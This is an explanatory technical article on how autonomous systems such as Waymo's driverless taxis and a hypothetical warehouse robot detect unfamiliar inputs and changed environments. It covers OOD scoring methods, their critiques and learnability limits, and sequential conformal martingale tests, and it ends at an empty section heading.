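# How autonomous systems detect unfamiliar environments and update themselves, and how such updates can be verified

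## Design conditions, changed environments and the adaptation loop

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts with little or no human supervision, such as a driverless taxi, a warehouse robot or a software agent that handles office work. Its engineers build and test it for a certain range of conditions. Once it is in use, conditions can move outside that range, slowly or suddenly. A person or a program then has to notice the change and decide whether to restrict the system, adjust it or replace part of it.

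In June 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a form that US law requires of manufacturers, describes thirteen events. In April six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks. On May 18 seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a lane closure. Waymo said that in the Bay Area events the software failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding some other hazard on the freeway, or both.

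Waymo, rather than the cars themselves, produced the remedy. After the Phoenix events, a safety committee restricted freeway driving until staff had changed how the fleet dealt with closures. The committee restricted it again after the Bay Area events. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), which acknowledged the recall on June 17, described that restriction as the interim measure and the remedy as still under development. However, Waymo had begun installing new software the day before, and every affected car had it by June 29. Waymo says the update improves recognition of construction zones, ranks them higher against other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Freeway trips began to resume on June 25, though Bay Area passengers were still waiting at the end of July,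 as Barmann reported in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026).

The incidents resumed in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counted eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. Paoletto reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) that California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the cars from the state's freeways because they kept entering active construction zones despite the corrective actions. Waymo filed a second recall, covering 4,488 vehicles, while the remedy was still unfinished. The company reported no collisions or injuries from these events, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

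The new incidents show that a fix from a large engineering staff left much of the problem in place. They do not prove that the June software failed at what it was written to do, because lane closures vary and the autumn ones may have differed from the spring ones. NHTSA is also investigating whether a Waymo update from late 2025 failed to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Claims Journal reported that most of the violations came after the company had announced the remedy.

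### The written domain and the training data

A system's *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the written list of conditions in which engineers designed it to work safely. California's regulations require it to cover conditions including geographic area, road type, speed range and weather. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with the state's Public Utilities Commission, contains an ODD that covers freeways, city streets and rural roads, at all speed limits and all hours, in all rain and fog. It rules out driverless operation when there is widespread snow or ice on the road, and it has no entry for construction zones.

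A Waymo heading for a row of cones on a Bay Area freeway in May was therefore within the stated conditions for which it was designed. The company reserves the right to restrict operations further at particular times or around particular road features, and it says its cars can reach a "minimal risk condition", for instance by pulling over, if they meet conditions outside the current limits. But a car can respond to leaving its limits only if those limits include the relevant condition and the car can recognise it.

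People can also change the list of design conditions without changing the software. Waymo did this each time it took its cars off freeways. California's regulator did it in November by changing the company's permit. Waymo then paused freeway trips in all its other markets too, as Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. This remedy is crude, and the operator loses the use of the machine in the excluded conditions, but it can be applied without waiting for new code.

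A system that has learned from data has a second, unwritten set of limits, which come from its *training distribution*, meaning the situations in its training data and how often each occurs. Developers often assume that the data a system meets in use will follow the same distribution. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review from the University of York, call this the closed-world assumption and argue that it fails for machines that work in open environments. Data are *out-of-distribution* (OOD) when they come from a different probability distribution than the data used to train or calibrate the system. The term applies to a single input or to a whole environment.

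Distributions can change in more than one way, and the type of change determines what a monitor can detect. Let x be an input, such as a camera image, and y the correct output, such as "pedestrian ahead". P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability that each output is correct given that input.

In a *covariate shift*, P(x) changes but P(y|x) stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The images are darker, but what counts as a pedestrian hasn't changed. A blurred camera, heavier rain than the designers expected, or driving a car built for American roads in Britain can also cause a covariate shift.

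In a *concept shift*, P(y|x) changes, so the same input now calls for a different output. Hodge and colleagues define the pure case, in which P(x) does not change, though in practice P(x) and P(y|x) can change together. Because the input distribution stays the same in a pure concept shift, a monitor cannot detect it from inputs alone and also needs data on outcomes.

Old training examples are still correct after a covariate shift, but they are unrepresentative of the new inputs. A concept shift makes some of them wrong, and a model that keeps training on them will learn relationships that no longer hold.

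Both definitions depend on which input and which output are meant, and an autonomous system has many. Hodge and colleagues describe such a system as a chain that senses, understands, decides and acts. A *component* is a replaceable part of the system, such as a perception model, a controller, a planning rule or a piece of code. Waymo's two causes belong to different stages of the chain. Failing to recognise a construction zone is a perception fault, while giving another hazard too much priority is a decision fault, which a better perception model would not fix.

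### Unfamiliar inputs, unfamiliar environments and the edge of the domain

People often conflate unfamiliar inputs with unfamiliar environments, which causes a lot of confusion about what a detector can do. An unfamiliar input is a single odd observation, such as a camera frame dazzled by low sun, and the next frame may be ordinary. An unfamiliar environment is a change in whatever produces the observations, and it can consist entirely of observations that look ordinary one at a time. For example, a city's traffic could switch from mostly cars to mostly bicycles without any individual bicycle looking unusual.

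Both of these differ from leaving the design domain. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's written domain, while a rare European sign that appeared in only a few training images is inside it, even though the model may never have learned it. They also consider a third failure, in which the training process leaves the model unable to detect a sign. A familiarity test may miss this failure, because the sign need not be unusual.

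The cars at the Bay Area closures were inside their written domain, but their software could still fail to recognise what was in front of it. That would be consistent with such closures being scarce in the training data, though Waymo's other explanation, a misplaced priority, does not depend on the scene being unfamiliar. A check against the written domain would have passed these cars, and even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs might have caught only some of the events.

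A system can also recognize a hazard and still respond wrongly. Waymo had filed a recall over flooded roads a month before the construction recall. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a higher-speed road could detect a flooded lane that might be impassable and slow down but fail to stop.

### A robot on a slippery floor

A hypothetical warehouse robot is a simpler example. It carries goods at 2 metres per second. A camera and a perception model find obstacles, and a controller decides when to brake. The controller contains one number that its engineers measured on the warehouse floor, the coefficient of friction between tyre and floor (μ = 0.6).

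On a level floor friction can slow the robot at a rate of at most μg, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The robot's mass cancels out. From a speed v, the shortest stopping distance is therefore

d = v² / (2μg).

With μ = 0.6 this gives 4 / (2 × 0.6 × 9.81), or about 0.34 m. The formula leaves out the robot's reaction time and assumes the brakes use all the available grip.

Over a weekend, contractors resurface the floor. The new coating has a friction coefficient of 0.2, a third of the old value, so the stopping distance is three times as long, about 1.02 m. The controller still uses the old value. If the robot starts to brake 0.34 m from a pallet, it loses only a third of its kinetic energy before hitting the pallet at about 1.6 m/s.

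The coating may look a little shinier in the camera images, but pallets, shelves and people look as they did on Friday, and the perception model still identifies them correctly, so almost nothing has shifted for that component. The controller, however, now has to brake at a speed and distance from an obstacle at which it could previously keep going, which is a concept shift. Hodge and colleagues use much the same case, a change in tyre friction, to illustrate a change in an environment's dynamics rather than its appearance. An alarm that monitors only the camera images will not go off here, even if it is working correctly, because the evidence of the change is in how far the robot slides.

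Whether the robot is outside its design domain depends on how the engineers worded that domain. If they wrote "dry, level indoor floors", the new floor qualifies, so the robot is inside the domain even though its controller no longer suits the floor. If they wrote "floors with a friction coefficient of at least 0.5", the robot is outside it. The second wording is safer, but it only helps if somebody measures the floor or the robot can estimate its own grip.

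### The adaptation loop

Engineers who build systems that change themselves usually organise the work as a cycle called MAPE-K, for *monitor, analyse, plan, execute* and *knowledge*. IBM developed it in the early 2000s for self-managing computer systems. The first four are stages that repeat in order, and each can read from and add to a shared store of knowledge.

In the warehouse, the robot monitors by recording its speed when it begins to brake and the distance it then travels. It analyses by comparing that distance with the 0.34 m its controller predicts, and by judging whether a string of one-metre stops reflects a real change or something like a patch of spilt oil. If the change is real, it plans a response, which may be to drive more slowly, put a new friction value into the controller, or train a different controller. It then executes the plan. The knowledge store holds the record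 of past stops, the model of how the robot brakes, the map of the building and the robot's requirements, such as never touching a person.

The stages differ considerably in difficulty, and each depends on the one before. Monitoring and analysis begin with deciding how unusual a single reading must be before the system treats it as significant. The next steps are detecting changes that show only over many readings and judging whether a change threatens the robot's task, since many changes are harmless. Planning starts with responses that leave the system unchanged, such as slowing down, then moves to adjusting an installed model with data from the site, and then to building a new component in a simulation of the site. Software agents can go further because they can modify their own tools and code.

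The basic cycle's weak point is that it goes directly from plan to execution without checking the plan. Suppose a fault in the robot's distance sensor makes it report every stop as shorter than it was. The robot raises its friction value, as if the floor had excellent grip, and starts to brake later. Every stage has worked correctly on the data it received, but the robot is now more dangerous than one that never adapts. Some later versions of the cycle, such as MAPLE-K, therefore add a stage that checks the plan before execution. Even when a change is sound, the old test results in the knowledge store describe the system as it was before the change, and someone must still have the authority, and in some fields the legal duty, to approve the result.

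### Updates for a fleet and updates by a machine

Waymo's response followed the same cycle, except that people carried out most of the steps. The cars drove into the closures, company committees reviewed the events, engineers wrote the software, and Waymo installed it on the whole fleet. Waymo finished updating the fleet six weeks after the Bay Area events. This is the kind of central update Hodge and colleagues have in mind when they ask developers to prepare an update strategy before deployment. The strategy covers what to do immediately when a monitor raises an alert, how to assess its impact, and how to fix the problem.

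The warehouse robot could complete its own cycle in a morning. It needs only a few stops to estimate the new friction value, and it learns about the floor it is on, which a distant engineering team may never hear about. However, a hundred robots that each adjust to a different floor soon become slightly different systems, so a test of one is weak evidence about the others. A company that sends one version to 3,871 cars can test that version once, at length, and learn something about all the cars from an incident in one.

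Many arrangements lie between the two. Machines can collect the data while the company trains and tests a new model centrally. Or engineers can limit in advance what a machine may change by itself, for example by letting a robot adjust only its friction value, and only between 0.1 and 0.6. They can then test the controller across that whole range before the robot leaves the factory. Such advance testing is much harder when the change is a new neural network rather than a single number.

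## Scoring a single observation as unfamiliar

Suppose the warehouse robot's perception model classifies each camera image as a pallet, a shelf or a person. It has to pick one of these even when the image shows a forklift, which never appeared in its training images. A detector tries to flag such cases using the numbers the model computes as it classifies the image.

The model first turns the image into a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, called *features*. Its last layer then combines the features into one number per class, called a *logit*, and the model predicts the class with the largest logit. The detector combines the features, the logits or both into a single number, the *OOD score*, and compares it with a threshold. All the scores described below are higher for more familiar inputs, so the detector flags an input whose score is under the threshold.

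Engineers usually set the threshold using familiar data held back from training, because they seldom have a representative sample of unfamiliar data. A common choice is a threshold that lets 95% of familiar inputs pass, as *MM++* (2026) does for its image detector. The detector then flags one familiar image in twenty, which at ten images a second is a false alarm every two seconds on average.

The rule sets the rate of false alarms but not the rate of misses, which depends on which unfamiliar inputs the system encounters. Researchers estimate misses by testing the detector on other collections of images. One measure is the share of unfamiliar images that pass at the 95% threshold, here called the miss rate. Another is the AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

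### Scores from the logits

The oldest of these scores for neural networks is the *maximum softmax probability*. The softmax function turns the logits f₁, …, f_K into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the score is the largest of them:

MSP(x) = max over k of exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j).

Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed this score in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). They warned that the probability is misleading on its own, because networks also give high probabilities when they are wrong or the image is unfamiliar. It is useful only to the extent that familiar images tend to score higher.

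The *energy score* keeps information that the softmax throws away. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the energy of an input as

E(x) = −log Σ_j exp(f_j),

leaving out a scaling constant that is normally 1. Familiar inputs should have low energy, so the detector uses −E(x) as its score. Three invented images show how the two scores differ.

| Image | Logits (pallet, shelf, person) | MSP | −E |
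|---|---|---|---|
| A pallet | 9, 2, 1 | 0.999 | 9.00 |
| A forklift, absent from the training data | 4, −3, −4 | 0.999 | 4.00 |
| A person half hidden by a shelf | 1, 8, 8 | 0.50 | 8.69 |

For the pallet, the exponentials of the logits are about 8,103, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 8,113. The softmax probability is 8,103 / 8,113, or 0.999, and −E is the logarithm of 8,113, or 9.00. Each of the forklift's logits is lower by 5, which divides every exponential by the same factor, so the softmax probability stays the same while −E falls by 5. With thresholds of 0.9 for the softmax and 6 for −E, the softmax detector passes the forklift, which is unfamiliar, and flags the person, who is familiar but hard to tell from the shelf. The energy detector classifies all three correctly.

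The logits in this example exaggerate the contrast, but Liu and colleagues report a real case where it is nearly as stark. Their network was trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. It gave a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11. Across six unfamiliar image sets, the average miss rate was 51% with the softmax score and 33% with the energy score. The gain in AUROC was much smaller, from 0.909 to 0.919, and the softmax score had the higher AUROC on two of the six sets.

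It is also unclear why the energy score should work. The standard training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, which, as the forklift example shows, do not change when every logit moves by the same amount. The loss therefore does not fix the level of the energy, although Liu and colleagues argue that training pushes energy down on familiar data. Trained networks tend to produce larger logits for familiar images, but nothing guarantees this for a particular forklift.

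### Distance between features

A different approach ignores the logits and measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, use the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures distance relative to how much the data normally vary in each direction. They average the features z of the training images in each class c to get a mean μ_c, and compute one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, that records how features spread around those means. The score of a new input is

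M(x) = max over c of −(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

which is the negative squared distance to the nearest class.

Suppose pallets vary a lot in one feature (variance 4) and little in a second (variance 0.25). An image 2 units from the pallet mean along the first feature has a squared distance of 2² / 4 = 1, which is ordinary for a pallet. An image 2 units away along the second has a squared distance of 2² / 0.25 = 16, which is very unusual. Plain distance is 2 for both images, so it would not distinguish them.

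In a test with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, this formula detected 54.5% of the house numbers at the 95% threshold, compared with 32.5% for the softmax. Lee and colleagues raised the figure to 96.4% by adjusting each image slightly before scoring it and combining scores from several layers of the network. The distance still depends heavily on the length of the feature vector, so unfamiliar images with short vectors go undetected. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) makes those images detectable by rescaling every vector to the same length before measuring the distance.

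### Ensembles and density models

An *ensemble* is a group of networks trained separately on the same task. The networks should agree where training data were plentiful, but elsewhere each may extrapolate differently. The detector separates this disagreement from ordinary ambiguity using entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 for a certain answer and 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) for an even split between two classes. It calculates the disagreement by subtracting the average entropy of the individual predictions from the entropy of the averaged prediction.

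If one network assigns probability 1 to "pallet" and another assigns probability 1 to "shelf", their average is an even split with entropy 0.69. Each network's own entropy is 0, so all 0.69 is disagreement. If both networks assign even odds to "shelf" and "person", the average again has entropy 0.69, but so does each network, so the disagreement is 0. Researchers call this disagreement *epistemic* uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that more data could remove. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) gives the usual reason for using it as an OOD score, which is that a model should have more epistemic uncertainty in a domain it never trained on.

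The most direct approach uses a *generative density model*, which learns the probability density p(x) of the training images without class labels. The detector flags any image to which the model assigns a low density. At first glance, density seems to be the right quantity to use, since an image that the training distribution almost never produces would be unfamiliar by definition.

### Whether the scores measure familiarity

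*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that none of these scores tests whether an input came from a different distribution. Distance scores find inputs with odd features, and logit scores find inputs whose class is unclear. Unfamiliar inputs can have either property, but the paper claims that measuring these properties instead leaves errors that no better formula can remove.

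Li and colleagues object to distance scores because training rewards a classifier only for features that help to separate the known classes. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 images of airplanes, cats and trucks until it was 95% accurate, then tested it on images of dogs. The network had never needed to tell dogs from cats, and the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

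A network trained on only three classes is easy to fault, so Li and colleagues also tested four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They built an "oracle", a linear classifier that, unlike any real detector, learned from labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar features, and they scored it on examples they had held back. On the harder image sets even the oracle made errors, so the features probably lack some of the information needed to tell the two groups apart. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses those features. That is slightly too strong, because a non-linear classifier might separate groups that a linear one cannot. In a larger comparison, the remaining error still exceeded 5% for a very large network trained on internet-scale data.

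The real detectors also fell well short of the oracle, because a distance adds up differences in every direction of the feature space, including directions that have nothing to do with whether an image is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues identified the main directions of variation in the familiar and unfamiliar features together and kept between 32 and 256 of them, choosing the number that worked best. Using only these directions raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. A detector in use cannot do this, because it would need the unfamiliar images in advance. Engineers also cannot pick the directions once and reuse them, because the 32 directions that helped most with one unfamiliar set made detection worse on photographs of textures and of plants and animals.

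Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, found the same problem in detectors that tune part of their formula on examples of unfamiliar images, as the full 2018 version of the Mahalanobis detector does. They fitted a linear detector to the features of ImageNet networks using such examples. Its AUROC was 0.989 on new images from the unfamiliar collection it had trained on, but 0.917 on a collection left out of training. For CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, the figures were 0.945 and 0.747. A score with nothing fitted to unfamiliar data reached 0.891 on ImageNet and 0.808 on CIFAR-100, so on CIFAR-100 the fitting made detection of the left-out collection worse. Most of the apparent gain came from recognising a particular collection of images. Tuning a single constant on a designated validation set, which is common practice, caused no such inflation.

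Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found support beyond photographs in 19 tests on seven datasets that included scanned documents and newsgroup posts. A classifier trained with labels distinguished familiar from unfamiliar items with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without those labels matched it. Balachandran also shows that the benchmarks can be fragile. One detector scored 0.326, far below chance, because the supposedly unfamiliar class was still in the data that defined "familiar". After Balachandran removed the class and retrained the model, the detector scored 0.911 on the same test.

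Logit scores share the weakness of the features, because the last layer computes the logits from them. They can also mistake uncertainty about the label for unfamiliarity, as the half-hidden person illustrates. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct and the softmax spreads its probability among them. These images are familiar by construction, yet when Li and colleagues used logit scores to distinguish them from truly unfamiliar images, the AUROC was only about 0.6. The reverse error also occurred. Pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, received such confident answers that every logit score performed at roughly chance level. Across 14 networks, the logit scores had an average miss rate above 60%.

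Later work has mostly accepted this distinction between an unclear label and an unfamiliar input. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) does not use OOD detection to judge its measure of uncertainty, because it treats the two as separate questions. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) studied classifiers trained on partly wrong labels and found that their low-confidence mistakes on familiar images received much the same scores as unfamiliar images. This confusion is sometimes harmless for a robot, since slowing down for a half-hidden person is sensible whatever the reason for the alarm. The confusion matters when an engineer reads the alarms as a sign that the building has changed, or collects the flagged images as examples of something new.

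According to Li and colleagues, the criticism also applies to ensembles, because they too measure uncertainty about the label. With unlimited familiar data, correct statistical inference would settle on one set of parameters and the ensemble's members would stop disagreeing, although unfamiliar objects would still exist. In their experiment, detection got worse as the training data grew, but they varied only the network's last layer. Networks with different features could keep disagreeing for much longer as the data grew, so the experiment is better evidence about the principle than about the ensembles engineers would install.

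Density models fail because they estimate only p(x), an input's density under the familiar distribution. Whether the input is more likely to come from somewhere else depends on its density under the unfamiliar distribution divided by p(x). Li and colleagues give an example with a single number as input. Familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect density model of the familiar data gives −2 and +2 the same score, although +2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far below zero, ranks larger numbers as more unfamiliar and gets 0.92. Li and colleagues also found that deliberately worsening a density model's fit to ImageNet features improved its detection.

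These detectors work better than the phrase "wrong questions" suggests. Odd features and unfamiliar inputs often occur together, which is why the detectors reach AUROCs of 0.9 and above on some benchmarks. But nobody can tell beforehand whether the next unfamiliar object will be like the house numbers, which a good distance score mostly catches, or like the dogs, which it misses.

### What newer detectors repair

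Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, try to separate the two kinds of evidence that older scores mix. The logit of the predicted class depends only on the part of the feature vector that points along that class's weight vector w, which the last layer learned in training. Yang and colleagues split the features accordingly:

z = z∥ + z⊥, where z∥ = (z·w / ‖w‖²) w.

The remainder, z⊥, has no effect on the logit of the predicted class, but for familiar images it tends to point in a direction typical of that class. CORE finds this direction by averaging the remainders of the class's training images, then measures the cosine of the angle between it and the new image's remainder. It puts this cosine and the energy score on a common scale and adds them. An image can therefore be flagged either because its logits are low or because its remainder points in an unusual direction for the predicted class.

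Yang and colleagues compared CORE with 16 other detectors on five combinations of network and training data. CORE had the highest average AUROC, 0.849. Energy alone averaged 0.806 and the cosine alone 0.813, so combining the two signals helps. The original Mahalanobis score averaged 0.745, but the Mahalanobis distance on rescaled features came second, at 0.836. Both CORE and the rescaled distance were steady, with minimums of 0.808 and 0.809, whereas one detector based on nearest neighbours dropped to 0.448 on one network. But at the usual threshold, CORE missed an average of 59% of the unfamiliar images in these tests.

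CORE addresses the part of the criticism about confident mistakes. If a forklift produces a strong "pallet" logit, the energy score will class it as familiar, but the remainder may still show that it is unfamiliar. CORE also partly addresses the problem of irrelevant directions, because it finds a useful direction for each class from familiar data alone. It can't distinguish dogs from cats if both produce the same features, because the remainder and every score computed from those features will also be the same. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their cosine gets weaker when the unfamiliar classes are very close to the known ones.

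Some detectors try to fix this with better features, taken from models trained on pictures paired with text. These features describe far more than the robot's few classes. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) compares each image with descriptions of the known classes and with "negative" texts that describe things outside them. With ImageNet as the familiar data, its AUROC was 0.967 on textures but 0.842 on NINCO, a set of images chosen to resemble ImageNet but not belong to it. The miss rate on NINCO was still 61%. The negative texts have to cover, to some degree, the unfamiliar objects that will appear.

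Making the classifier more accurate does not always improve detection. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of the same network, each trained differently. As accuracy rose, detection first improved and then declined, and the results depended strongly on which detector was paired with which training method. Engineers who retrain the perception model therefore have to test its detector again, even if the new model is more accurate.

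### What any detector can learn from familiar data

Learning theory addresses the more general question of how well any algorithm could do if it learns only from familiar examples. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, consider a set of possible situations, each pairing a familiar distribution with an unfamiliar one. Detection is *learnable* over that set if, as the familiar data grow, some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error achievable with the rules available to it, at a rate that holds for every situation in the set.

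When familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap in arbitrary ways, they prove that this is impossible for any but a trivial set of rules. That isn't very surprising, since the same image may then belong to both groups. Their more striking theorem covers situations in which the two never overlap. Detection is still not learnable over all such situations if three conditions hold:

- for every input, at least one available rule would flag it;
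- the rules have a finite VC dimension, which is a standard measure of how flexible a set of rules is;
- there is no upper limit on how many different inputs a rule can accept as familiar.

Typical neural networks meet these conditions when the inputs are continuous. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension normally guarantees that enough data will lead to a good rule. Here the guarantee fails because the training data include only familiar examples. Suppose the training images contain red, blue and green pallets, and a yellow one arrives. It may be a familiar kind that the sample happened to miss, or it may be something the detector should flag. The training data are consistent with both possibilities, so whether an algorithm accepts the yellow pallet or flags it, it will do badly in one of the two cases.

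Fang and colleagues prove a companion theorem for AUROC that applies even to a finite set of possible inputs, provided the set is larger than a bound that depends on the VC dimension. The number of possible digital camera images is finite but astronomically large. Fang and colleagues also prove positive results for narrower sets of situations, and conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

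Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, get more encouraging results by using a weaker requirement. Fang and colleagues require *uniform* learnability, in which the number of examples needed for a given accuracy is the same for every situation and so can be stated in advance. Under *non-uniform* learnability, the algorithm must still eventually stop and reach that accuracy, but the number of examples it needs may depend on the unknown distribution.

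They prove that detection is non-uniformly learnable if every familiar input is more than some distance τ from every unfamiliar one, and the algorithm is given the value of τ. The proof uses an algorithm that draws a ball of radius τ around each training example and accepts only inputs that fall inside a ball. No unfamiliar input can pass, because none lies that close to a familiar one. False alarms are common at first, but become rarer as more examples fill the familiar region with balls. If the familiar region also has a known maximum width, detection is uniformly learnable. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that the gap is essential, since detection can fail to be learnable even non-uniformly when the two groups merely do not overlap.

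The two papers are therefore consistent, and the practical questions are whether the gap exists and how many examples the balls require. Covering a cube of side 1 with balls of radius 0.1 takes at least 25 balls in two dimensions but nearly ten million in ten. Real images occupy only a small part of the space of possible images, which reduces the number needed by an unknown amount. Engineers can instead look for the gap among the network's features, where there are fewer dimensions and classes form tighter groups, but the dogs' and cats' features overlapped, so no positive τ would have been correct. The theorem supports a detector for a limited purpose, such as telling warehouse scenes from obviously different ones, but it doesn't guarantee that the detector will recognize an object as unfamiliar when it resembles a familiar one.

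### Why the camera misses the slippery floor

All of these results assume that unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones, which may not be true on the resurfaced warehouse floor. Fang and colleagues write the AUROC as a function of only the score and the two input distributions. If the camera produces the same distribution of images after the weekend as before, a random new image is as likely to outrank a random old one as the reverse. The AUROC is then 0.5 for every image score, however good the network is and however many training images it had.

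A sensitive detector might react to the coating's slight shine, but it would react just as readily to a glossy floor with excellent grip, and it would miss a film of fine dust that reduced grip without changing how the floor looked.

The same kind of score works well when its input includes the outcome of braking. Suppose that stops on the old floor varied around the predicted 0.34 m with a standard deviation of 0.05 m. A stop of 1.02 m on the new floor is an error of 0.68 m, or 13.6 standard deviations. In one dimension, the squared Mahalanobis distance is the square of that number, about 185, while a typical stop on the old floor would score about 1. Any reasonable threshold would flag the new stop, but ruling out a local patch of oil still takes several such stops in different parts of the building.

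## Detecting a changed environment from a stream of observations

A detector that judges one observation at a time has many chances to be wrong. If it flags 1% of familiar frames and the camera delivers ten frames a second, it raises about six false alarms a minute. If the frames were independent, only about one minute in 400 would pass without an alarm. A threshold that flagged only one familiar frame in a million would still produce almost one false alarm a day. It would also miss far more unfamiliar frames than the usual threshold, which flags 5% of familiar frames.

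A sequential test keeps a running total of evidence that the environment has changed. Each new observation can raise or lower the total, and the test limits the chance of a false alarm over the robot's whole working life. An engineer could instead have the robot wait for several odd observations in a row, but would have to choose how many, and a floor that is slippery only in places may never produce an unbroken run.

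### Ranking each stop against the record

Each time the warehouse robot brakes, its score is the difference between the distance it travelled and the distance its controller predicted, ignoring the sign. Nobody needs to know how these errors are distributed, because the test uses only their ranks. The *conformal p-value* of a new stop is, roughly, the fraction of all scores so far, including its own, that are at least as large as its own. With n earlier scores v₁, …, vₙ, it is

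p = (number of scores larger than vₙ₊₁ + u × number equal to vₙ₊₁) / (n + 1),

where u is a random number between 0 and 1 that settles ties. The new score always ties with itself.

Suppose the record holds 19 stops from the old floor. A new stop with an error of 0.68 m, larger than any of the 19 recorded errors, gets a p-value of u/20, which is at most 0.05. A new stop with the tenth-largest error of the 20 gets a p-value between 0.45 and 0.50.

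Scores are *exchangeable* if every order of the same scores is equally probable, as with independent measurements from an unchanging source. The newest score is then equally likely to have any rank, so its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the robot adds each score to the record after ranking it, the p-values are also independent, so a long run of small ones is evidence of a change. Conformal prediction, which also supplies thresholds for predicting robot failures, uses the same ranks.

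Successive video frames are not exchangeable, even in an unchanged building. A robot that waits for a minute in front of one shelf records 600 nearly identical scores, and these alone can make a test of exchangeability raise an alarm. *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) even tests whether its method can detect a series in which each value depends on the one before. Stops at different places and times come closer to being exchangeable, although brakes still hot from one stop can affect the next.

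### Betting against the old floor

To combine the p-values, imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that they are not uniform. In the version that Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use, each observation multiplies the wealth by

1 + ε(p − 0.5),

where the gambler picks ε from −1, 0 and 1 before seeing p. Choosing −1 makes money from p-values below 0.5, choosing 1 makes money from those above it, and 0 means no bet. While the scores are exchangeable, p averages 0.5, so the factor averages 1 whatever the choice and the bets are fair. The gambler's wealth is then a *test martingale*, a martingale being a quantity whose expected next value equals its current one.

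Ville's inequality limits how often such a gambler can get rich by luck:

P(wealth ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c.

This is because the gambler could decide in advance to stop on reaching c. If that happened with probability q, the average final wealth would be at least qc, but fair bets can't raise the average above 1, so q is at most 1/c. An alarm set at a wealth of 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely, however long the robot works, whereas the frame-by-frame detector had a 1% chance of a false alarm on every frame, at ten frames a second.

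Suppose that every p-value on the resurfaced floor is 0.05 and ε = −1. Each braking then multiplies the wealth by 1 + (−1)(0.05 − 0.5) = 1.45. The wealth is about 86 after 12 brakings and about 125 after 13, which sets off the alarm. A single slide on spilt oil also multiplies the wealth by 1.45, but the ordinary stops that follow tend to reduce it again.

Thirteen brakings is a long time to wait when the robot is running into pallets. One reason for the delay is that ranks don't reflect the size of an error, so slides of 0.2 m and 0.7 m beyond the prediction count the same if both exceed everything in the record. The other is that the bet is cautious. It multiplies the wealth by at most 1.5 at each step, so the wealth needs at least 12 steps to reach 100, however long the slides are. The robot would do better to slow down after the first long slide and use the test to decide whether the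 floor has changed.

In practice the gambler doesn't know the right ε in advance, so WATCH spreads the wealth over all three values and keeps moving some of it between them, a strategy known as a jumper. MAPIE's *Online martingale exchangeability tests for a deployed classifier*, a guide to an open-source library, presents the jumper and a "plug-in" strategy, which estimates the distribution of the p-values as they arrive. The plug-in strategy can react to more kinds of change but needs a warm-up period.

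### Harmless and harmful shifts

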